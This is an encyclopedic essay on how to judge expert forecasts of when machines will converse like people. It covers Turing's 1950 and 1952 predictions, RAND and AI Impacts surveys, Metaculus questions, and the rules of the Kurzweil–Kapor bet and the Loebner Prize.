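# Judging expert forecasts of when machines will converse like people

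## What a forecast of machine conversation has to state

Forecasts of machine conversation are predictions about when computers will talk with people as well as people talk with one another. Experts have made them since at least 1950. Some name a year and a standard that the machine must reach. Others offer a phrase such as "within this century" or "in the far future", and readers decades later have to work out what would have counted as being right. The best-known forecast is by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed a conversation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and predicted how well computers would play it in about fifty years.

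A forecast is a claim about a future event that one can attach a date and a probability to. Many sentences about the future sound like forecasts but are very hard to judge. This section's sample sentence, said at the start of 2001, is "Machines will be fluent in human conversation within this century." Most listeners would feel they understood it, but they might still disagree in 2100 about whether it had come true.

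Much of the forecast's ambiguity is in the event it predicts. "Fluent" might mean that a machine answers in correct sentences, that it can converse for an hour on whatever a stranger brings up, or that the stranger cannot tell it from a person. The speaker did not name a language, or say whether the conversation would be typed or spoken, or whether one machine in a laboratory would be enough or machines had to be in everyday use. The date is clearer. In 2001, "this century" runs to the end of 2100, so the forecast is a deadline claim, meaning that it predicts the event will happen by a fixed date. However, readers cannot tell from it whether the speaker had 2010 or 2099 in mind.

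The forecast gives no probability. People say "will" when they are 99% sure and also when they are 60% sure and speaking loosely. The speaker presumably also assumed some conditions, such as that research would continue. If governments banned the research in 2030 and nobody resumed it, the speaker might argue that the forecast had lapsed rather than failed. Nothing in the wording supports that argument, so a judge does better to treat an unconditional forecast as unconditional and record the likely assumption beside the verdict.

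### Turing's forecast of 1950

Half a century earlier, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had specified more of these details. It began with a game in which a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. This game led to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and, in most versions, a hidden person, and must say which is human. If ten of thirty judges choose the machine as the human, it has fooled a third of them.

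Turing forecast that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with storage for about 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than ..." of identifying the players correctly "after five minutes of questioning". The digits are binary, so the storage comes to about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the capacity Turing gave for the computer then running at Manchester.

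The 70% in Turing's forecast is the maximum rate at which interrogators would correctly identify the machine, not his confidence in the forecast. Random guessing would be right half the time, so he was predicting that five minutes of questioning would improve on chance by at most twenty percentage points. He indicated his confidence only with the words "I believe".

Turing's statement is careful, but he never gave the number of interrogators needed for a sound result, as Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. With too few, a machine can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose interrogators catch a machine 85% of the time in the long run, which is well short of Turing's standard. With ten interrogators, there is about an 18% chance that seven or fewer will catch it, making it appear to meet the standard. With a hundred interrogators, that would almost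 never happen.

Gonçalves also finds four different pairings of players in the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, two machines, machine and man), and the forecast comes just after the last. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure, and Gonçalves concludes that a machine prepared specially for the test is not a valid player. The forecast does not include this restriction. It is about programming computers "to make them play the imitation game", which sounds much like special preparation, and a judge who added the restriction would be judging a different forecast.

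It is also unclear whether 70% was a pass mark. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's writings, argues in his introduction to Turing's paper that the man-and-woman game sets the standard, so the machine does well enough if interrogators go wrong as often with it as with the man. By that standard, if interrogators go wrong in 40% of games with a man, a machine that misleads them in 30% fulfils the forecast but fails the test. But Turing later asked, with the forecast in mind, what steps to take "if the experiment is to be successful", so he seems to have regarded the lower standard as some sort of success. "Pass mark" is an acceptable name for the 70% if it isn't taken to mean equality with a person.

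Turing set out the assumptions behind his forecast near the end of the paper. He reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage figure in the forecast. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested teaching a machine much as one teaches a child. He also expected engineers to make the advances required. He did not write these assumptions into the forecast as conditions, so the forecast would simply have been wrong if nobody had ever paid the sixty programmers or tried the quicker method.

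Gonçalves objects to reading the passage as a plan for a trial. He sees the test as a thought experiment and the 30% of mistaken identifications as a round figure for a cultural change. Turing described that change two sentences later, when he predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Turing's paper gives this reading some support. When he considered running the experiment at once, he replied that he was asking whether "imaginable computers" would do well, a question to which nobody can attach a date. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Whatever else he was doing, Turing made a prediction there that others can check.

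### The 1952 broadcast

Two years later Turing gave a figure that seems to clash with the first. He took part in a BBC discussion, recorded and broadcast in January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". Copeland's *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?* quotes the same words.

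Proudfoot and Copeland are not independent sources, since Proudfoot credits Copeland, her colleague, with the argument she is making. Both rely on a written text. No recording survives, and all four speakers departed from the original script before they went on air, so it matters which version one cites. The BBC Written Archives Centre keeps the final version. File *AMT/B/6* in the Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge, contains two copies of an undated typescript.

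The test had also changed. Turing and Braithwaite (1952), in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, discussed a version in which a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jury judges "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real man instead of the machine, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

Whether the two forecasts conflict depends on how these events relate. Write *E* for the event of 1950 (five minutes, at least 30% of identifications wrong) and *H* for the event of 1952 (no questions barred). If every machine good enough for *H* would also manage *E*, then *E* cannot come later than *H*, and for any year *t*

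P(*E* by *t*) ≥ P(*H* by *t*).

A forecaster who expects *E* around 2000 and *H* no earlier than 2052 is predicting two different events, and the predictions satisfy this inequality in every year.

How much harder *H* is than *E* is debatable. Turing had already let the interrogator range over "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" in 1950, so a free choice of subject was not new. Neither Proudfoot nor Copeland reports a five-minute limit for the later version, and longer questioning would make the machine's task harder. But a "considerable proportion" might well be 30%, and if "any chance" is read completely literally, *H* requires less than *E* and the forecasts do conflict.

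Turing may have given the longer figure because he had grown more cautious. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious". If Clow's guess is right, the figures could differ even if the tests did not. Turing would have changed his mind rather than contradicted himself, and each forecast would need to be judged separately.

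Copeland goes too far when he calls it an urban myth that Turing predicted a pass by the end of the twentieth century. He has a case if passing is defined strictly, but he relies on what Turing said in 1952, and that does not undo the dated forecast Turing published in 1950. Copeland also praises "at least 100 years" as "sensibly vague", but the phrase is only a not-before claim, meaning that the event will not happen before a given date, here 2052. An earlier success would prove Turing wrong, but he could not be proved wrong by any delay after 2052.

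### Rules, years and scores

To be usable, the sample sentence needs the details its speaker left out. Forecasters call the written rule for judging a forecast right or wrong a resolution criterion. The one in *What Next?* (1999), a list of research goals for information technology, is based on Turing's forecast and requires a computer system to win the imitation game at least 30% of the time. Two people applying it could disagree about the result because it doesn't give the number of games or describe the judges. Later writers have set stricter tests. With Turing's standard, the sample sentence might become: "There is an 85% chance that by the end of 2100 some computer program will get at least 30 out of 100 ordinary adults to mistake it for the human, after five minutes of typed conversation with the program and a person."

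That version has one date and one probability. Many forecasters give a median year, the year by the end of which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A judge can learn little about the sample sentence from a median year, because two forecasters who both answer 2050 might give very different probabilities for 2100, such as 60% and 95%.

A distribution over years removes the ambiguity by giving the probability that the event happens by each year, with any remaining probability assigned to "never". In a rough version, our forecaster might give 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, with another 5% for after 2100 and 10% for never. This distribution includes her median year, 2050, and her probability for the sample sentence.

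A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. One simple rule counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the probability, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 85% scores 0.0225 if the event happens by the deadline and 0.7225 if it does not, while one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Compared with the 50% forecaster, the 85% forecaster loses more by being wrong than they gain by being right. A forecaster who said only "will" cannot be graded this way until someone assigns a probability to the word.

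### The order of work

The judge of a forecast like this first establishes its exact words, who said them and when, from the original if it survives. A reader who knows only Turing's broadcast, for example, will wrongly deny that he ever named the year 2000. Next, the judge defines the event by writing a resolution criterion that the forecaster could have accepted at the time. The judge then has to turn the time phrase into a date or a span of dates, and finally recovers the probability from the wording or from anything else the forecaster said about the odds.

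The judge checks the outcome only after choosing the criterion, because whether machines now pass depends heavily on that choice, and a judge who looks earlier can pick the criterion that gives the preferred result. Someone who wants Turing to have been wrong about the year 2000 can require full equality with a human player, while an admirer can say that he predicted only a 30% success rate, or that his real forecast was a hundred years. The judge then works out the score from the probability and the outcome, and finally weighs the source by asking what the forecaster knew and what track record he or she had.

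## What experts and forecasting platforms have predicted

Turing's forecasts were one man's opinion. In the 1960s researchers began asking groups of experts about the future of computing, and websites now collect running estimates from anyone who signs up. Nearly all the organisers asked about related achievements, such as translating a text or doing every job a person can do, rather than about conversation itself. The answers are still relevant to the sample sentence, but a reader has to work out in each case whether a machine could do what was asked about without being able to converse.

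### RAND's expert panels, 1963–64

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran the earliest of these exercises. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, 82 of whom completed at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents sat on six panels, and the panels on scientific breakthroughs and on automation both considered machines that handle language.

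Panel members answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, without meeting as a group. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer told them how the group had answered and, for some items, why a minority disagreed. This procedure, the Delphi technique, lets people change their minds without being swayed by a good speaker or feeling bound by something they said publicly.

Each published date is the median of the panel members' median years. In the second round, members of the science panel spread the probability of each event over a series of periods running from 1965 to beyond 2013. Gordon and Helmer found each member's median year, by which that member's probabilities added up to 50%. They then published the middle one of these years, with the quartiles on either side. A quarter of the members' years fell before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one. The quartiles therefore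 measure disagreement between members but not how unsure any one member was.

Both panels expected automatic translation soon. Gordon and Helmer drew these dates as bars on charts, but they listed the items in order of median year and printed the years for several neighbouring items, so the dates can be estimated. The science panel's "automated language translators" come after new materials for ultra-light construction (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975). The automation panel placed a translator with correct grammar somewhat later, between the tracking of all air traffic (1974) and widespread automatic decision-making in management (1979). Translation is a poor stand-in for conversation, though, because a translator has to produce good sentences in another language but doesn't have to think of something to say.

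The automation panel's other language item was closer to conversation, because the machine had to understand questions and answer them. Its definition changed so much between rounds that the panel in effect dated three different events. The first was computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, for which the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

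Gordon and Helmer offer this as an example of what clearer wording can achieve, though they admit that they found no general pattern of success with it. Between the last two rounds, the gap between the quartiles shrank from 40 years to 16, or 40% of its former width. For the automation panel's repeated questions, the gap typically shrank to 73% of its former width. The new definition, rather than the exchange of opinions, probably produced some of the agreement. It also made the event easier to achieve, since a machine could meet the definition by picking the right answers on a printed sheet.

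These dates are less well supported than the total of 82 respondents makes them seem. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, and the membership changed as people dropped out and others joined. The 1990 date therefore rests on the views of roughly fifteen people, and Gordon and Helmer concede that not all members could be equally competent on every item.

In the study, uncertainty grew with how far away an event was expected to be. On average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the time until the median date. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, the quartiles would fall near 1988 and 2024. By that standard, the panel agreed unusually closely about the IQ machine, for which the usual spread would have been about 1981 to 2007. Members of three panels also named the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically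 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For the IQ machine, whose median was 26 years away, this ratio suggests a 90% year of about 2011.

Gordon and Helmer compressed the time scale on their charts beyond 2020. The next marks are 2025, 2035, 2050 and 2100, after which the scale advances by centuries and ends in "never". They remarked that precise dates so far ahead are "clearly not very meaningful". Allowing "never" as an answer is one reason to report medians. If four of fifteen panel members say "never", the median is still a year, but the average is undefined.

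Gordon and Helmer then turned the results into short descriptions of the future, and their wording changed with the date. They wrote that translating machines "will" enhance communication by 1984 and that automation "will" have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. For 2100 they listed developments with a median no later than that year, but "not as a prediction of the state of the world". They were recording what thoughtful people regarded as conceivable, and said they did not claim a consensus. Someone who read only these descriptions would think the panels were nearly certain about 2000 and only speculating about 2100, although both descriptions were based on median years.

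People looking back at predictions can leave out the dates. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an article for RAND, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true but does not mention that the panels had expected them in the 1970s. Someone judging the sample sentence could ignore the panel's date, because any year up to 2100 will do, but a translator that arrived decades late would count heavily against a forecaster who had named 1975.

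### Surveys of researchers, 1972–2009

In 1972, the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 people working in or close to artificial intelligence when they expected a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a survey of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, reports that fewer than a third of the respondents expected such a system by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer.

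The median answer was thus fifty years, which AI Impacts finds hard to reconcile with the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. That seems broadly right, but the median is only approximate. The main answers were twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty, so a respondent who expected to wait thirty-five years had to round. The middle respondent could have had almost any year from the mid-1990s to the 2020s in mind.

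Michie did not ask for probabilities either. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom quote his report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes their own polls of 2012 and 2013. About half of Michie's respondents called the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Readers cannot tell what probability each respondent meant by these words.

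A year after Michie's survey, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), a group from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, used the Delphi technique to survey AI experts in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They listed hypothetical products that might come out of AI research and asked the experts when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. Asking for both dates is sensible because the speaker of the sample sentence left open whether a single machine in a laboratory would be enough. If an expert thinks a prototype will take twenty years and a commercial product thirty-five, they could give either number when asked only when "machines" will do something. Firschein and colleagues thought that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

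In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The median answer was more than fifty years. The organisers also asked how soon people would understand the basic mental steps of thought well enough to simulate them, and 19 participants (21%) answered "never".

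Of the twelve surveys that AI Impacts listed in 2015, only one was about the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises this study, in which Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. The others included people running research at small organisations, two researchers at large companies and a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research. People who attend such a conference are likelier than most to think that AGI is near.

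The participants estimated when machines would pass an online test for third-graders, pass a Turing test, do science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpass human ability. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The 90% date was about 2.1 times as far from 2009 as the 50% date, a slightly longer tail than RAND's panels had given their events. If we treat the three dates as a rough distribution over years, the group gave the sample sentence a chance of more than 90%, because 2075 is well within the century. This distribution is a composite, because the median participant for one date may not have been the median participant for another.

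It is less clear which Turing test the participants had in mind. When some of them asked, Baum and colleagues encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation, because chatbots might find a trick for getting through five minutes. Participants who did not ask may have been predicting when a machine would pass the five-minute test in Turing's paper, which is easier. The 50% dates are also uncertain, though less so. AI Impacts reads the questionnaire's "best estimate" as the 50% date, but one participant's answers suggest that he or she took it to mean something else.

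Baum and colleagues also asked the participants to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, though a typing error made it $1 billion in some copies of the survey. The predicted dates moved by only a few years. The participants agreed that superhuman ability would come last, but not on the order of the other achievements. Baum and colleagues had thought that machines might manage social conversation long before Nobel-level science, as people do, but some participants evidently disagreed. They may have regarded the Turing test as a test of everything a person can do by typing, including Nobel-level science if an interrogator asked for it.

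A survey from a few years later gives some reason to doubt that these dates reflect views about the Turing test in particular. In 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred leading AI researchers, of whom 29 replied, when a machine would be able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. According to AI Impacts, the median dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075, almost exactly what the conference-goers had said about the Turing test. Perhaps both groups thought that holding a conversation and doing most jobs were about equally hard. But they may also have been expressing a general feeling about the pace of AI in round numbers, in which case they would have given similar dates for any impressive event.

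### AI Impacts' surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has also run its own survey four times, inviting researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The main event they forecast is "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

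*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the year by which the combined answers reach 50% in each edition. It was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, but eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time.

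The largest change by far came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a shift of thirteen years, which implies a forecast of 2060 rather than 2059 in the 2022 survey. The organisers kept the questions nearly identical, so changes in wording cannot explain much of the shift. But they expanded the survey from about 700 participants and two publication venues to 2,778 participants and six venues, so some of the shift could reflect who replied. Comparing only respondents from the original two venues would better measure how far opinion had moved.

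AI Impacts gathered the latest figures in December 2024, so they are also older than their publication date suggests. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed the 1,580 that remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found its names.

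A forecast of when machines will do every task better than people also sets a latest date for fluent conversation, if conversation is one of those tasks. As with the events in Turing's two forecasts, the easier one cannot come later. Researchers who give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042 are therefore committed to at least a 50% chance of fluent conversation by then, and might well give it 90%. The limit is less secure for the Turing test, because AI Impacts told respondents to leave out aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. Passing for human could fall under that exception, so a machine might do every task in the required sense and still lose the imitation game.

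The survey also covers narrower events. In the 2023 edition, the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 of AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, and of AI composing a song that listeners could not distinguish from a popular musician's new work. The criterion for the song is similar to that of the imitation game, except that listeners cannot question the composer.

### How the question changes the answer

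AI Impacts also asked about human-level machines using the term "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents to the latest edition put it at 2098, 56 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio reports that the organisers cannot fully explain the gap, though the definitions and the phrasing may account for some of it.

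This gap, between two dates from the same survey of the same profession, greatly affects the probability someone would give the sample sentence. Someone who starts from 2042 will probably settle on a high probability, because that date is more than half a century before the end of 2100, while someone who starts from 2098 gets a minimum barely above 50%. The earlier date is more relevant here, since conversation is more naturally a task than an occupation, but the size of the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

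The answer also depends on whether respondents have to supply a year or a probability. The page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) distinguishes a "fixed-probabilities" form, in which respondents name the years by which an event has given chances of happening, from a "fixed-years" form, in which they give the chance that it happens by given years. People tend to give later forecasts when they have to supply the probability, though both forms would produce the same distribution if people had a complete one in mind. For example, a researcher might name 2045 as the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, but give only a 35% chance when asked about 2045.

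The sample sentence has a fixed date, the end of 2100, so a judge estimating what researchers would have thought of it would ideally use answers to the fixed-years form. Most published results are median years, and a probability worked out from them may be higher than the one the same people would have given if asked directly about 2100.

Analysts must make further choices before reporting a single year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, which means guessing what the respondent believes about all the other years, and then combines the curves. Suppose three researchers' curves give 95%, 30% and 25% for 2045. An analyst who takes the mean gets 50% and reports 2045 as the group's 50% year, while one who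 takes the median gets 30% and reports a later year. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and people who read the headline rarely learn which method was used.

The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, rather than asking them for dates. Around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every twenty years, getting all the way to human level would take two hundred years, far longer than the other surveys suggest. An advantage of Hanson's question is that the experts had seen this progress for themselves. But his arithmetic assumes a constant speed, and it is not obvious what "10% of the way" to human ability means. AI Impacts included similar questions in its 2016 survey and, at a first look, did not find such long waits, so Hanson's result may partly reflect his small, informal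 sample.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast answers to questions and revise their forecasts whenever they like. The site combines the forecasts into a running estimate, which avoids one weakness of the surveys, whose results can be well over a year old when they appear. Because the estimate can change at any time, a figure from the site means little without the date it was read.

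The question closest to the sample sentence is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which concerns a deliberately hard version of the test. In October 2025 the estimate from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, with a range from 9 November 2026 to October 2033. The question stays open until 1 January 2100, a year before the sample sentence's deadline. To agree with the sentence, the forecasters would have to put nearly all of the probability before that date. They seem to do so, since the upper end of their range is 67 years before the end of the century.

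The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. In another question on the site, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, Barnett (2020) asked for the probability that Kurzweil will win. On 30 October 2025, the forecast was 85%, from 525 forecasters.

If the range for the long test runs from the 25% point to the 75% point, as is usual on Metaculus, the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 is between 50% and 75%, and probably not far above 50%. That is some thirty percentage points below the figure for the bet. The forecasters may regard the bet as the easier test. But three times as many people had answered the question about the bet, over a longer period, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups. People may also have answered differently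 because one question asked for a date and the other for a probability, as happened in the surveys, although here the effect would go in the opposite direction.

Metaculus forecasters also appear to expect a machine that can pass to do much more than talk fluently. On a related question, 41 of them estimated that an AGI system would follow 1.33 years after a machine passes what the site calls the silver Turing test. On another, about 2,700 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. AI Impacts' researchers, answering in December 2024, did not give even odds until 2042 to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Parity is presumably easier to reach than that, so the two groups do not strictly contradict each other, but only a very large difference in difficulty would fully reconcile their forecasts.

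### The forecasts side by side

The dates in the table are median or 50% years unless it states otherwise.

| When asked | Who answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | RAND science panel, about 15 per round (Gordon and Helmer) | Automated language translators | Between 1971 and 1975 |
| 1963–64 | RAND automation panel, about 15 per round (Gordon and Helmer) | Translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 |
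| 1964 | RAND automation panel, last round (Gordon and Helmer) | Machine that answers IQ tests in English and scores above 150 | 1990 (quartiles 1984 and 2000) |
| 1972 | 67 people in or near AI, asked by Michie (AI Impacts) | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022, from coarse answer choices |
| 2009 | 21 people at the AGI-09 conference (AI Impacts) | Passing a Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
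| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences (Portfolio) | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 700 AI researchers (Portfolio) | Same | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (Portfolio) | Same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (Portfolio) | Same | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Same survey (Portfolio) | All occupations open to automation | 2098 |
| October 2025 | 175 forecasters (Metaculus) | Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 10 May 2029 (range November 2026 to October 2033) |
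| October 2025 | 525 forecasters (Barnett) | Pass in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030 | 85% chance |

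## Deciding what counts as fluent conversation

"Fluent in human conversation" could mean several different events, which might happen decades apart. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) repeated a warning from one of his earlier books that machines able to pass the test "will not arrive on a single day" because people define it differently. He expected a period of premature claims that knowledgeable observers would debunk, and thought machines would have passed the test long before most people agreed that they had.

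### What "fluent" could mean

A woman with a strong Polish accent can speak fluent English without being taken for a native speaker. Similarly, a machine could converse well with people who know it is a machine, and the sample sentence, read literally, requires only that. To pass the Turing test, a machine must be mistaken for a person, and either event could come first. A machine might converse superbly but give itself away by knowing too much, or it might pass for a bored teenager for five minutes without being able to hold a conversation anyone would want to continue.

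Mitch Kapor conflates impersonating a person with conversing as well as one in *Why I Think I Will Win* (KurzweilAI, 2002), his essay for his bet against Kurzweil. He starts with impersonation, then requires the machine to communicate by text "at least as competently as a person" on any subject within human experience. A machine could meet that requirement without pretending to be human.

The length of the conversation can move the date by decades. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber suggests one could argue that ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' statements back into questions, fulfilled Turing's forecast some thirty-five years early. That is generous to ELIZA, whose users were not trying to tell it from a hidden person. But Shieber thinks Turing's test requires judges to do no better than chance after open-ended conversation,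 and he saw nothing close to that in 2014, almost half a century after ELIZA.

Judges with no time limit usually take more than five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) let interrogators decide when to stop, and they took about 14 minutes on average when one of the players was a computer and about 24 minutes when a man was imitating a woman. A machine can also use up a fixed time limit with long replies, leaving room for fewer questions. A judge at a 2014 contest told Shieber that the five minutes there covered two conversations at once, with slow responses, so a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each player.

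The choice of judges also matters. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. If we apply Turing's limit of 70% correct identifications, the same machines would pass with the least familiar listeners and fail with the most familiar. This comparison is rough because the figures include recordings of two people talking. Li and colleagues expect the test to get harder as the public becomes more used to AI, so "ordinary adults" in 2090 may be tougher judges than those in 2001.

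A machine may be fluent in English but poor in Welsh, and a pass mark set for one language does not necessarily suit another. In Li and colleagues' test, listeners judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Chinese. A machine judged human 65% of the time would be 5 percentage points behind people in Chinese but 22 points behind them in English.

A machine might converse fluently in one laboratory years before the public can use anything like it. The plural in "Machines will be fluent" suggests that the speaker meant more than a single demonstration.

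### The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil and Kapor spent months settling these matters for their bet, and KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they agreed on. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name someone to serve in their place, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses the third member.

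The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", hidden people whom the judges compare with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, since a judge who recognised a friend could immediately rule that candidate out as the computer. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, from inside or outside the body, so judges can't use another program to spot the computer and foils can't let a program write their replies. The computer may not contain a biological human or biological neurons, so nobody can win by hiding a person inside it.

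Each judge then interviews each of the four candidates by instant messaging for two hours, making eight hours per judge and 24 hours altogether. Text hides the computer's voice and appearance, and two hours is long enough to expose a program that forgets what it has said or relies on stock replies. The candidates may invent their life histories. Otherwise, a judge could expose the computer by asking where it went to school, which wouldn't test how well it converses.

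After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer needs at least two of the three judges to label it human. By itself this would be a fairly lenient test. If every judge labels exactly one of the four candidates a machine, a judge choosing at random would pick the computer a quarter of the time. If judges instead picked it half the time, it would still get the two votes it needed in half of all trials. A judge who labelled all four candidates human would also count as fooled.

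The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two foils. Suppose all three judges label the computer human but rank it 2, 3 and 2, for a median of 2. If the foils' medians are 4, 3 and 1, the computer matches or beats only one of them and fails. Even a charitable judge must therefore compare the candidates, and the computer must do about as well as a typical foil, though it need not beat the best one.

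The computer must succeed on both counts. But with only three judges, luck plays a large part. The rules describe a single trial, while a session consists of at least three, and they don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent and a computer has a 30% chance of passing each one, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three, a 22% chance of passing at least two, and a 3% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them, although the foundation need not hold more than two of these. If passing any one trial were enough, the same computer would have about a 96% chance over two early sessions and the final one.

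The committee would have to settle this, along with the equipment, the instructions to everyone taking part and the checks against cheating. It also chooses the judges "using its best judgment", and no rule requires them to know anything about AI. The committee could appoint three trusting novices without breaking the rules, although Kapor imagines "a smart judge bent on exposing" the computer in his essay. The rules also don't name a language or discuss typing speed. If the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent, Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change them. If either is unavailable, the committee decides.

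### The Loebner Prize and the Metaculus test

The Loebner Prize was a contest for conversational programs that ran from 1991 to 2019. *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) lists a bronze medal and $2,000 for the annual winner, a silver medal and $25,000 for passing a typed Turing test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for passing a test that also included sound and vision. The bronze went to the most human-like program each year, according to *Loebner Prize*, a University of Exeter page about the 2011 contest, so a program could win it without coming close to passing for a person. A forecast that a machine would "win the Loebner Prize" was therefore of little use unless it named the medal.

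To earn the silver medal, a program had to fool half the judges. By 1998 half the judges were AI experts, which Powers expected to keep out programs that relied on ELIZA's tricks. But a program could still qualify by fooling every layperson and no expert. The conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year.

The gold medal's requirements were never clear, so a forecaster who predicted a gold medal could have had any of several standards in mind. Powers called the audio-visual condition "as yet undefined" and suggested modelling it on show-and-tell. The organisers would hand the contestant an object to examine and discuss, using whatever senses it had, so that the test would not penalise a blind or deaf person. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program would have to sound and look like a person. Temtsin and colleagues describe the gold as requiring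 a robot body, while the Exeter page mentions only responses "indistinguishable from a human".

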